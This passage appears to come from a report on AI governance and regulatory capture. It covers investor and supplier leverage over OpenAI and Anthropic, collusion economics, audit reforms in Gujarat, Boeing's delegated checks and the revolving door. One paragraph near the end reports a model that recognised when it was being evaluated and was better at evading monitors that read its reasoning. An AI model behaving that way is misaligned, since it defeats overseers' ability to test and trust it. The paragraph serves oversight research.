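Under the earlier contracts, Microsoft had no right to technology that OpenAI developed after reaching artificial general intelligence, and OpenAI's board decided when that had happened. Under the new agreement, an independent panel must make that decision, and Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032 whatever the panel concludes. The board has therefore lost most of its ability to resist Microsoft by threatening to cut it off from future models.

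David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and an expert witness for Musk, testified that in both the 2023 investment and the restructuring, the nonprofit gave up significant value without properly evaluating what it got in return. Musk's side had paid him between $300,000 and $375,000 by then, and his opinions rested on facts that Musk's lawyers had yet to prove.

Randall Jackson, a lawyer for Microsoft, replied that the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion. He asked Schizer whether lack of money stopped OpenAI from pursuing any part of its mission. Schizer answered that if the board had done its duty, OpenAI could have had more, Piedmont Exedra reported. Nadella also defended the partnership, saying it had created "one of the largest nonprofits in the world", though he knew of no grants the nonprofit had made and no full-time staff there before March 2026.

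Jackson's figure shows that the nonprofit did very well compared with having no deal, and without Microsoft's money and computers there might have been little to own. But Schizer asked whether it could have got better terms. If 26% is worth $200 billion, each percentage point is worth about $7.7 billion, so even a small mistake in the negotiation would have cost more than most charities will ever have. Without a record of how the directors valued what they were giving up, nobody can tell whether they made such a mistake. The jury did not decide whether the terms were fair, because it found that Musk had sued too late.

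Neither argument has much to do with oversight. A foundation with $200 billion can pay for extensive safety testing, but that wealth also gives it a financial reason to want OpenAI's products to sell.

### Anthropic's cash and commitments

Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September 2026, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The company expected to keep about $117 billion more from its November share sales, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). How long this money would last depends heavily on what counts as spending.

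| Measure of spending | Per month | $146.6 billion lasts | $263.6 billion lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-quarter operating expenses, with no revenue | $5.8 billion | 25 months | 45 months |
| Third-quarter operating loss | $0.19 billion | 65 years | 116 years |
| Purchase and lease commitments through 2030, spread evenly, with no revenue | $8.8 billion | 17 months | 30 months |

The operating loss is the best guide to Anthropic's position in the autumn of 2026, and by that measure the company hardly needed investors. Mowshowitz notes that it had spent little of the money it had ever raised, and that it took in more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. Hutcheson (2026) also uses Anthropic as the example in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, which argues that financing is unlikely to be the bottleneck for computing growth in the near term.

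Anthropic's spending commitments make that position less secure. The company has promised to spend $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, with about half due by the end of 2030. About $213.8 billion of the total is cancellable or conditional, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Some contracts require payment for capacity that Anthropic doesn't use. The payments scheduled through 2030 average more than the roughly $5.7 billion a month that the company earned in revenue in the third quarter, so it can meet them only if its sales keep growing or investors keep funding it.

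A long pause would therefore be expensive. If Anthropic's directors stopped releasing new models for a year and customers left for competitors, the company would still have to pay most of its computing bills.

### Suppliers that own shares

In November 2026 Anthropic sold $26 billion of shares privately to Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners, alongside its public offering. Five of the seven already supplied it with chips or computing capacity. After these sales Amazon owned about 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%. Amazon could have reached 23.8% by converting all its loans into shares, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Both Amazon figures exceed the 12% cap on its stake mentioned earlier, so the cap may cover only some kinds of shares.

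None of these shares carries an ordinary vote, but the contracts give the suppliers other kinds of influence. Rijo reports that Google can make some of its funding depend on Anthropic reaching revenue targets. This writes into a contract the kind of condition Altman described to OpenAI's staff in 2022. By November, $20 billion of Google's funding was still conditional. Google's purchase of $10 billion of shares counted toward that sum, so Anthropic received half of the $20 billion without having to meet the conditions. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of shares as Anthropic received and installed its chips.

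Broadcom leases chips to Anthropic and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes (promises to pay later) instead of rent. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if issued during what the contract calls a Breach Period. On $10 billion of notes, the higher rate would add about $400 million in the first year. According to *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (Dina, 2026), Anthropic warned in a filing that the loan creates potential conflicts of interest.

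The cloud companies' online marketplaces also brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Google is Anthropic's supplier, shareholder and sales channel, and it also sells its own Gemini models in competition with Claude.

SpaceX has the most direct way to say no. Under two contracts, Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, more than half of its average monthly operating expenses in the third quarter. Either company can end the contracts on 90 days' notice, starting in January 2027 for one and March for the other. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) point out in *Anthropic, Amended* that these dates come before the arrival of the capacity meant to replace SpaceX's. Even with $260 billion in hand, Anthropic might not find enough chips to replace SpaceX's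 in three months.

Using these rights would also hurt the suppliers. SpaceX would lose a customer paying $3.1 billion a month, and Broadcom would endanger its own loans. Zinner cautions that the contract rights do not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. Anthropic is also less exposed than OpenAI was when it depended on Microsoft alone, because it has several large suppliers. But those suppliers all benefit when Anthropic uses more chips, so they might all press it not to slow down.

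### State-owned investors

Anthropic's backers include sovereign wealth funds from Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi, which invest their governments' money. These funds may want things that private investors don't, such as data centres on their own territory or early access to models for their governments. Those governments can also offer land, energy and permits, so their influence is harder to measure by the size of their stakes.

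A developer can more easily refuse a funder's request when it has plenty of cash and other sources of money. Anthropic's public offering raised $93.5 billion, so the company probably doesn't depend on any one fund. A fund's ownership of shares is also not evidence that it has applied pressure. A developer with six months of cash and only one government willing to pay would find it much harder to refuse a request.

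### Pressure without a captor

Competition can push a company in the same direction as a demanding investor. A rival that releases a model early wants customers and may not care how Anthropic's board votes. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, this is not capture, because nobody set out to divert the board. One way to tell competitive pressure from capture is to imagine replacing the investor with one that has no view on the decision. If the pressure would remain, it comes from competition.

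A difficult case is Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitments to hold back models on safety grounds regardless of what its rivals did. As Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own, but thinks slowing down the most advanced AI is useful only if the whole industry does it. Anthropic also says in the prospectus that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to speed up its own AI research. On this reasoning, a developer that pauses alone gives up its influence and leaves the lead to companies that may be less careful.

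Mowshowitz objects that the prospectus plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The change itself is also open to objection, because a promise to pause unilaterally matters only when rivals keep going. A company that drops the promise because rivals have not paused has removed it in the situation it was written for. The company's argument is weaker if a pause by a leading developer would persuade others to pause or prompt governments to act, but nobody has tested whether it would.

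Investors stood to gain from the change. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, and investors would probably have been less willing to pay that price for a company that might unilaterally stop releasing models. But these facts are also consistent with the founders acting purely out of fear of their competitors. Showing capture would require evidence like Murati's notes from 2022, which link a specific request to a named investor and a payment.

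It is also unclear whether the trustees supported the change, opposed it or had any say in it. Zinner dates the trust's present right to elect four of the seven directors to the same month, February 2026, but the timing alone does not establish their role. Trustees who objected would have had to work through the directors they elected.

Google's revenue targets for Anthropic make it harder to tell competition from capture. If Anthropic paused and lost customers to a rival, it could miss a target, and Google could then withhold money without mentioning the pause or even objecting to it. That would count as capture only if Google had set the target to discourage pauses, or later used it that way. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic blacked out the targets in the contracts it published.

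## Control of the information that overseers receive

The public has no right to see the revenue targets that Anthropic blacked out. Directors and committee members can usually demand a company's documents, but only if they know what to ask for. Chen, the council member with the pivotal vote, could not ask about a failed test because the company had never mentioned it.

### The price of an honest report

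*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988; final version 1991) presents an influential economic model of this problem. The model has three levels: a principal, an agency and a monopoly. The principal, the US Congress in the paper's example, sets the terms on which the monopoly operates. The monopoly knows whether its own costs are low or high. The agency has the time and expertise to investigate those costs, but it doesn't always find proof of them. Congress relies on the agency's report, and the agency can hide proof it has found but can't fake it.

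A company with low costs gains from the agency's silence, because it can then collect the payment meant for a company with high costs. It may therefore offer the agency something to keep quiet. This could be money, but Laffont and Tirole also mention future jobs, personal friendships and an end to public criticism of the agency. The company has no reason to make such an offer if

(1 + *λ*) × (*s*₁ − *s*₀) ≥ *Φ*

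- *s*₁ is the agency's income if it reports that the company has low costs.
- *s*₀ is the agency's income if it reports that it found nothing.
- *Φ* is what the company loses if the truth comes out.
- *λ* is the extra cost of paying for silence. To give the agency something worth $1, the company must spend $(1 + *λ*), because bribery carries legal risks and favours are worth less to the agency than cash.

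The agency gives up *s*₁ − *s*₀ by staying silent, so the company has to make up at least that much. Suppose *Φ* is $12 million and *λ* is 0.5. If the agency earns $5 million more for revealing the secret, the company can buy its silence for $7.5 million and still gain $4.5 million. If the agency earns $8 million more, its silence costs $12 million, and the company gains nothing by buying it.

Congress can also reduce what the company stands to lose. Suppose it wants a high-cost company to cut its costs by an amount *e*, and must pay *ψ*(*e*) to compensate for the effort. A low-cost company that passes for a high-cost one collects the same payment. But its costs start out lower by an amount *Δβ*, so it needs to cut only *e* − *Δβ*, and it keeps the difference:

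*Φ* = *ψ*(*e*) − *ψ*(*e* − *Δβ*).

If *ψ*(*e*) is *e*²/2 in millions of dollars and *Δβ* is 2, then asking for a cut of 7 gives *Φ* = 24.5 − 12.5 = $12 million. Asking for a cut of 4 gives *Φ* = 8 − 2 = $6 million. The smaller demand halves the reward the agency needs, but a company whose costs really are high then does less to reduce them.

The last row of the table adds a second inspector, who is not in Laffont and Tirole's model and has a 20% chance of exposing the agency's silence. Exposure would cost the agency $20 million, so the expected penalty is $4 million, which halves the reward needed to get the agency to report.

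| Situation | *Φ* | *λ* | Smallest reward that keeps the agency honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $12 million | 0.5 | $8 million |
| Favours become harder to pass on | $12 million | 2 | $4 million |
| The company has less to lose | $6 million | 0.5 | $4 million |
| A second inspector may expose the silence | $12 million | 0.5 | $4 million |

If Congress sets these terms correctly, nobody pays a bribe. Laffont and Tirole call actual collusion the tip of the iceberg, and the rules meant to prevent it the larger, hidden part. A lack of detected bribes is therefore poor evidence that an agency was never under pressure.

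Pressure from groups with opposite aims doesn't necessarily cancel out. Laffont and Tirole add to their model local residents who suffer from the company's pollution. When Congress is poorly informed, it offers a weaker contract, which reduces output and pollution, so the residents can also gain from the agency's silence. The residents want the agency to hide proof that the company's costs are high, while the company wants it to hide proof that they are low. An AI council could face similar pressure from a developer that wants to suppress a failed test and a rival that wants to suppress a reassuring one.

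In AI oversight, the principal could be a safety committee, and the agency could be an outside auditor or the developer's own safety team. The sums would be much larger. If a bad report would cost the developer $300 million and *λ* is 0.5, the auditor would need a $200 million reward for honesty, which no committee could pay. If the report caused only a month's delay, costing the developer $15 million, the reward could fall to $10 million. Milder consequences make honest reports more likely but do less to stop a dangerous model.

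### What OpenAI's directors did not know

OpenAI's old board had no agency of this kind and relied for information on the chief executive it was supervising. Tasha McCauley testified that OpenAI's founders had designed the nonprofit to resist pressure from investors, but according to Piedmont Exedra's account of her testimony, this design depended on the leadership keeping the board informed.

The best-supported example of a company failing to inform its overseers is OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Helen Toner, a board member at the time, said on a podcast that Fortune (2024) covered. She accused Sam Altman of withholding information for years, misrepresenting events at the company and sometimes lying outright. She repeated the point about ChatGPT under oath in the Musk trial, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT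 launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Robertson and Lopatto reported that she had seen screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little, but she concluded that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role".

Another former director, Shivon Zilis, testified that the whole board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times. Zilis works for one of Elon Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she is not a neutral witness, but she and Toner agree on this point. Managers might simply have thought the release didn't need the board's attention, because OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview and it used a model from a family that the company already offered to developers. But the directors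 had no chance to judge that for themselves.

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's New Yorker investigation, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, reports that an employee took McCauley aside as she left a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT there without completing a required safety review. Altman, who was responsible for telling the board, had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said the breach "was kind of completely ignored".

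McCauley found out because one employee was willing to talk. That employee had the agency's role in Laffont and Tirole's model, but with no reward for speaking up and some risk to their career. In the model's notation, *s*₁ − *s*₀ was zero or negative, so the company didn't have to offer anything for silence.

The third allegation, about GPT-4 Turbo, is harder to assess. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely said it didn't need one, Piedmont Exedra reported. Mira Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her that a new model did not need to go before the company's deployment safety board, which reviews models before release, according to AI Directory. She sent the model to the board anyway, TokenFeed adds. If she was describing GPT-4 Turbo, the review did take place, which contradicts part of Molo's claim. Ilya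 Sutskever can't resolve this because he later admitted that he did not know the facts. Murati's testimony also covers only what Altman told her, so it remains unclear what he told the directors.

Farrow and Marantz report two further gaps in the information available to overseers. Altman had privately agreed with Greg Brockman and Sutskever to resign as chief executive if they both asked him to, and the board was alarmed when it found out. All three men confirmed the pact, though Brockman called it informal and Altman disputed how the reporters described it. The second gap concerns the board's minutes. When OpenAI created its capped-profit company, the director Holden Karnofsky objected that the deal undervalued the nonprofit. According to notes from the time, he voted against it. A lawyer for the board warned that his dissent might prompt an investigation, and the minutes recorded an abstention.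 OpenAI says several employees remember him abstaining. If the notes are right, a state official who checked the minutes would have found no sign of his objection.

Altman denies misleading anyone. When Molo listed Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had accused Altman of lying or of deceiving them, Altman replied that he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). He attributed his dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. DW reported that he answered "I do not think so" when asked whether he had misled people in business. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers publicly rejected Toner's and McCauley's account on OpenAI's behalf in 2024 and pointed to the outside review they had commissioned.

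These general answers leave the omissions about ChatGPT and India largely unexplained. The testimony doesn't prove that Altman intended to keep the board ignorant, because a busy chief executive can forget to mention things. Either way, the directors could not evaluate a release or a breach that they had not heard about.

### How OpenAI decides on a release

Under OpenAI's release procedure, the Preparedness Framework, the internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Altman or a delegate then decides on the release, and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can overrule that decision. Stokel-Walker reports that the committee can also require changes to safety procedures without ordering a halt.

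The committee therefore depends on work that the company's staff have already done. In September 2024 OpenAI said that its leaders would brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models. The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework lets the committee review decisions and demand reports. Neither document sets a minimum time between when the committee first sees the evidence and when the model is released. California's agreement with OpenAI gives the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, the right to attend the company's board meetings and receive the safety information that the directors get. This helps him learn about a problem early if managers have told the directors about it.

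The committee's options can depend on when it receives the test results. Suppose the company finishes testing 21 days before a planned launch, the advisory group then takes ten days, and the chief executive takes another four, which leaves the committee a week. If repeating a disputed test takes two weeks, its members must decide whether to halt the release before they know the result. Delay favours the company only if the launch date stays fixed, so a rule that began the review period when the committee received the full results would remove much of the advantage.

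Safety test results need interpretation. Robertson and Lopatto reported that Toner testified that building AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut way to test for safety. Toner also said the methods of OpenAI's safety board had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time. Someone who summarises uncertain results can make them look reassuring without writing anything false. Kolter and Paul Christiano are AI researchers and should be better at noticing this than most of the old directors were, but a summary can also leave out tests they have never heard of.

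The committee could ask the Foundation's own staff to check. But Molo pointed out at the trial that Altman was then chief executive of both the Foundation and the company, according to The Mendocino Voice. Foundation staff who found a problem with one of his decisions would be reporting on their boss.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An overseer can also send in outside inspectors, but their independence depends on who hires them. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to commission a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, who measured its pollution and reported to the state regulator. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not audit a factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

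Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that these protections had largely failed. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, well below the estimated cost of doing one properly, which suggests that auditors were skipping measurements. Working with the regulator, the researchers ran a two-year trial on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half at random and changed four things for that group:

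- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, then about $900, whatever the report said.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

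Auditors reported that 93% of the factories that kept the old system met the limit for airborne particles, but repeat checks found that 59% were over it. Auditors had placed 73% of their readings just below the limit, where they would attract little attention, while only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of auditors' readings wrongly showed that a factory met the limit. The reforms cut this to about 5%.

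Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at factories in the reformed group, which no longer chose or paid their auditors. The reforms therefore didn't work simply by attracting more honest firms.

The factories responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group than in the comparison group. Most of the reduction came from water pollution at the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. The fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group enlarge the estimate, which shrank to 0.11 when Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings.

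The four changes correspond to parts of Laffont and Tirole's condition. Random assignment and central payment made it harder for a factory to reward a lenient auditor, which raises *λ*. Paying auditors for accuracy widened the gap between *s*₁ and *s*₀, and repeat checks added a possible penalty. But the researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests it had a separate effect, though the researchers didn't randomise that step.

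The regulator's willingness to punish also mattered, because factories would have had little reason to clean up if it had never acted on honest reports. In the year before the trial, it had cut off utilities to about 10% of these factories at least once.

### Boeing's delegated checks

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) went further than Gujarat. It has too few engineers to examine every part of a new airliner, so it lets the manufacturer's own employees do much of the checking and approve some of the work on its behalf. Boeing selected and paid the employees who did this for the 737 MAX, and they answered to Boeing managers. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down.

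The US House transportation committee's final report, from September 2020, describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly. He judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they told the agency.

In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides what training pilots need. The group did not know that the MCAS software could operate at low speeds, and it removed references to the software from its report. Manuals and training materials for American airlines then left it out as well. A jury later acquitted one of the two pilots of fraud, and prosecutors never charged the other.

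The FAA had delegated checks to manufacturers for decades while flying became much safer, so the crashes don't show that delegation always fails. But the oversight of Boeing had two separate weaknesses. The Boeing employees who did the checks had reason to stay silent, and the FAA's independent staff relied on Boeing to tell them what had changed. Replacing those employees with government inspectors would have fixed only the first weakness.

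### Auditors and tests for AI

Reuters reported in December that six American AI companies had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditors will have the same conflict of interest as those in Gujarat before the trial. An auditor who delays a profitable release may lose that client and get a reputation that deters others.

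A central fund could pay AI auditors easily enough, since their fees would be tiny compared with a developer's spending on computers. Assigning auditors at random would be harder. At least 34 audit firms took part in the Gujarat trial each year, but far fewer organisations can test an advanced AI model, and some of those may already work for the developer or one of its rivals. If only two or three were eligible, a developer could stay on good terms with all of them.

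Repeat checks would also have to be more frequent than in Gujarat. If an auditor there falsified ten readings, each with a 20% chance of a repeat check, there was an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that a second inspector would check at least one. But a developer may release only a few major models a year. If an auditor hides one serious failure and the committee rechecks 20% of releases, there is an 80% chance that it won't recheck the release with the failure. The committee would therefore need to repeat some of the important tests for every major model.

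The Boeing case shows a problem that paying auditors more wouldn't solve. Even an honest auditor can test only the version of the model that the developer supplies, and only for as long as the developer allows access. If engineers later change the model or remove a safeguard, the audit no longer describes the product that people will use. Auditors would need proof that the tested and released versions are the same, and the developer would have to report later changes, as Boeing should have done with MCAS.

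Overseers with little time or money may also accept the developer's own tests because they are free and ready to use. The developer can then influence them cheaply, without bribing anyone, and may believe its own results. Overseers become more dependent if the developer's AI model also writes the test questions, grades the answers and summarises the findings for the committee, because a flaw in that model could affect every stage. Committee members could keep the full records and have people, or another company's model, regrade a sample. That would catch many errors, though models that learned from similar data may miss some of the same ones.

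Duflo and colleagues noted that factories knew when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls for the day. AI models may now be able to do something similar without the developer's help. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, reported more signs that the model recognised when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Repeating a test at a second laboratory won't reveal that a model behaves differently in ordinary use if the model recognises both tests. The closest equivalent to an unannounced factory visit is a check on the model's behaviour in ordinary use, and overseers need the developer's records to do that.

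## Lobbying, careers and shared outlook in government AI agencies

Government agencies that oversee AI depend on developers for test results, as private safety committees do, and they also get many of their ideas and staff from the industry. A company can't appoint or legally bribe the officials who supervise it, but it can influence them lawfully in three ways. It can supply the arguments and technical knowledge they use to write rules. Officials may also expect to work for the company later, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with it. Finally, its staff may have the same education, friends and assumptions as the officials, which makes the company's position seem like common sense to them.

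Suppose an official must decide whether developers have to pass an outside test before each release. A company has sent her a 60-page paper on the cost of delays. Its engineers earn three times her salary, and several are friends from her doctoral programme. Nobody has offered her anything, and she may sincerely conclude that the test is unnecessary. Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture would be hard to apply here, because outsiders could not easily tell whether the paper had changed her mind.

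### What companies tell regulators

In an early study, Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed AI policy experts about how the industry gains influence. They identified channels that include agenda-setting (influencing which problems officials discuss), information management, status, and influence over academics and the media. Such interviews show what informed people suspect, but they can't establish how often companies succeed.

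Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for the same kinds of influence in news reports. Seven researchers met weekly for ten months and drew up a list of 27 mechanisms in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, pressure through markets, evasion of the law, and influence over research and public debate. They then searched 100 articles for these mechanisms. They had collected 25 of the articles themselves, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the European Union's AI Act.

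The study found 249 instances, and all but 11 articles contained at least one. Apart from attempts to shape public debate, the most common were breaking existing laws and interpreting them in contentious ways. The revolving door appeared ten times, and in four of those cases an official still owned part of a company while in office.

These counts depend heavily on which articles the researchers read. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles they collected themselves, but in 3% of the Reuters articles. Labelling the articles also required a lot of judgement. Two people read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion and dropped any label that one of them thought the evidence didn't support.

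The list is also much broader than capture as Carpenter and Moss define it. It includes exaggerating what AI can do and complaining that rules are unfair, which companies may do without changing any official's mind. Birhane and colleagues accept that their study doesn't measure how much capture occurs or whether any mechanism altered a regulation. The study is best read as a catalogue of ways companies might apply pressure, and it probably misses the least visible ones, since news coverage leaves out private meetings that journalists don't hear about.

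American agencies publish most of the comments they receive on proposed rules, so outsiders can check part of what companies tell the agencies. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They wanted to test the theory of information capture, which holds that companies gain control by submitting more technical material than anyone else can match.

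The comments gave this theory little support. Comments from universities, civil-society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as comments of the same length from individual companies. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of companies, which mostly cited websites. Companies were no more likely than other organisations to cite their own work, but when they cited their own research, 64% of it had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 39% for universities.

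But a company may influence an agency without citing much. If it is the only source of a fact about its own model, it has no outside work to cite, and the agency cannot easily check the fact. Trade associations, which usually speak for companies, cited legal sources at more than three times the companies' rate, so companies may be relying on them to make legal arguments. Companies can also make their case in meetings, through the media or before Congress. Tran and colleagues conclude only that public comments alone are probably not how companies capture regulators through information.

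### Jobs after government

An official who hopes to work for a company may go easy on it without any agreement. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) points out that bribery requires an explicit deal, which a whistleblower can expose. With the revolving door, an official only has to notice whom the company has hired before and how those people treated it in office, which leaves little for ordinary anti-corruption rules to detect.

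Whether officials really behave this way is disputed, and the two best-known studies seem to contradict each other.

Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture*, found that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them, and were also more lenient toward other firms that might have hired them. The patents granted to these firms had broader claims, and later patents cited them less often, a sign of lower quality. The study covered more than 10,000 examiners and a million applications, according to a blog post by the law firm Boult, and about 1,000 of the examiners left for law firms that file patents for clients.

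deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes*, followed 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets. The lawyers worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. About a third of them left for private law firms, The New York Times reported. If they had been currying favour, their cases should have ended more gently. An early version of the study found the opposite for lawyers who joined firms that defend companies against the SEC. Their cases recovered a larger share of investors' losses, and more often led to criminal proceedings or named the chief executive as a defendant, according to IR Magazine. The published version still found some evidence of favour-seeking, but concluded that most of the results fit lawyers who were building or displaying their skills.

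Both findings can be true, because a strict decision affects an official's job prospects in two ways. It can show skill, which raises the chance of an offer by *r*, and it can annoy a possible employer, which lowers the chance by *g*. If the job is worth *J* more than staying in government, then

expected career gain from a strict decision = *J* × (*r* − *g*).

Suppose *J* is $500,000. For a securities lawyer who wins a hard case, *r* might be 5 percentage points and *g* 2 points, so being strict is worth $15,000. For a patent examiner who rejects an application, *r* might be 1 point and *g* 4 points, so being strict costs $15,000. These numbers are invented, but there are good reasons to expect a difference in that direction. A law firm that defends companies doesn't pay its clients' fines, gets more business when the SEC is aggressive, and wants to hire people who know how to win. A firm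 that files patents benefits every time an examiner approves an application, and rejecting one does little to show unusual talent. Fraud cases also attract publicity and go before judges, while an examiner makes many small decisions that few people check.

Neither study rules out every other explanation. The best lawyers may both win bigger penalties and get better job offers, without the prospect of a job making them tougher. Hayes (2015), in a published discussion of the SEC study, also examines how it measured career incentives and the strictness of oversight, which nobody can observe directly. The patent findings are harder to explain by personality. An examiner who was lenient by nature would presumably be lenient every year, but examiners' leniency was strongest in years when firms were hiring and weaker in recessions.

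Nobody has published a comparable study of AI agencies, but the formula suggests how incentives might work there. AI companies employ people to find dangerous flaws in models before release, so a government tester who finds one shows a skill they pay for. Recommending that the company delay the release shows no additional skill and could cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars. Testers who hope for a job in industry would therefore have a reason to look hard for problems and a reason not to recommend a delay. The US and UK institutes began without the power to license models, so their staff have mostly faced the first incentive, which is more benign. Giving the institutes the power to block releases would strengthen the incentive not to recommend delays.

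A tester also has fewer possible employers than a securities lawyer. If only four or five companies build the most advanced models, a tester who offends one of them loses access to a large part of the job market.

### Cultural capture

In 2014 the legal scholar James Kwak used the term "cultural capture" for influence that works through identity, status and relationships. Writing about the financial crisis, he argued that regulators are more easily persuaded by people they see as part of their own group, people they look up to, and people they know socially. An official influenced this way gets nothing in return and may believe she is serving the public.

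Cultural capture differs from ordinary persuasion because officials give the same argument more weight when the right person makes it. In the earlier example, it would be cultural capture if the official would not have accepted the same 60-page paper from a stranger at a consumer group. Outsiders can almost never tell whether she would have, and she may not know herself.

Career patterns provide some indirect evidence. A ProMarket article looked for links between the SEC's enforcement division and lawyers who sue companies on behalf of shareholders, work that officials have long called an essential supplement to the SEC's own. None of the division's upper or middle managers in January 2020 had done such work, and the article identified only five lawyers there in 2019 who had. None of the lawyers it identified in the division in 2015 had left to do traditional work of this kind. The article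 suggests that cultural capture may explain this pattern, though pay and the hiring preferences of firms that represent shareholders could also produce it.

*Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) calls the research on departing SEC enforcement staff inconclusive and suggests that senior officials may pose a greater danger than junior ones. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) summarises an argument that the movement of SEC division heads through the revolving door exposes the agency to cultural bias, and notes that researchers' conclusions about the revolving door differ by agency.

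The UK AI Security Institute has had close ties to AI companies from the start. It grew out of a 2023 Downing Street meeting between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Meyer reported in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (2025) that in February 2025 the government changed its approach to AI safety and separately signed a deal with Anthropic on improving public services. The deal made the government a partner of a company whose models its institute tests.

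These events show that company leaders had the access and status that Kwak considered important, but not that officials came to share the companies' views. A government that wanted to test unreleased models in 2023 had to talk to the few people who could supply them.

### Moves between AI companies and governments

Britain's AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. The people who have recently moved from government to AI companies mostly came from the top of government.

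| Person | Role in government | Role at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Dean Ball | White House adviser and main drafter of the 2025 AI Action Plan | Head of strategic futures at OpenAI since mid-2026 |
| Dan Driscoll | US Army secretary | OpenAI's counsellor on national security since November 2026 |
| Chris Liddell | Deputy White House chief of staff in Donald Trump's first term | Anthropic director since February 2026 |
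| Rishi Sunak | British prime minister | Adviser to Anthropic |
| Matt Clifford | Author of Britain's AI action plan and adviser to two prime ministers | Senior role at Anthropic since September 2026 |

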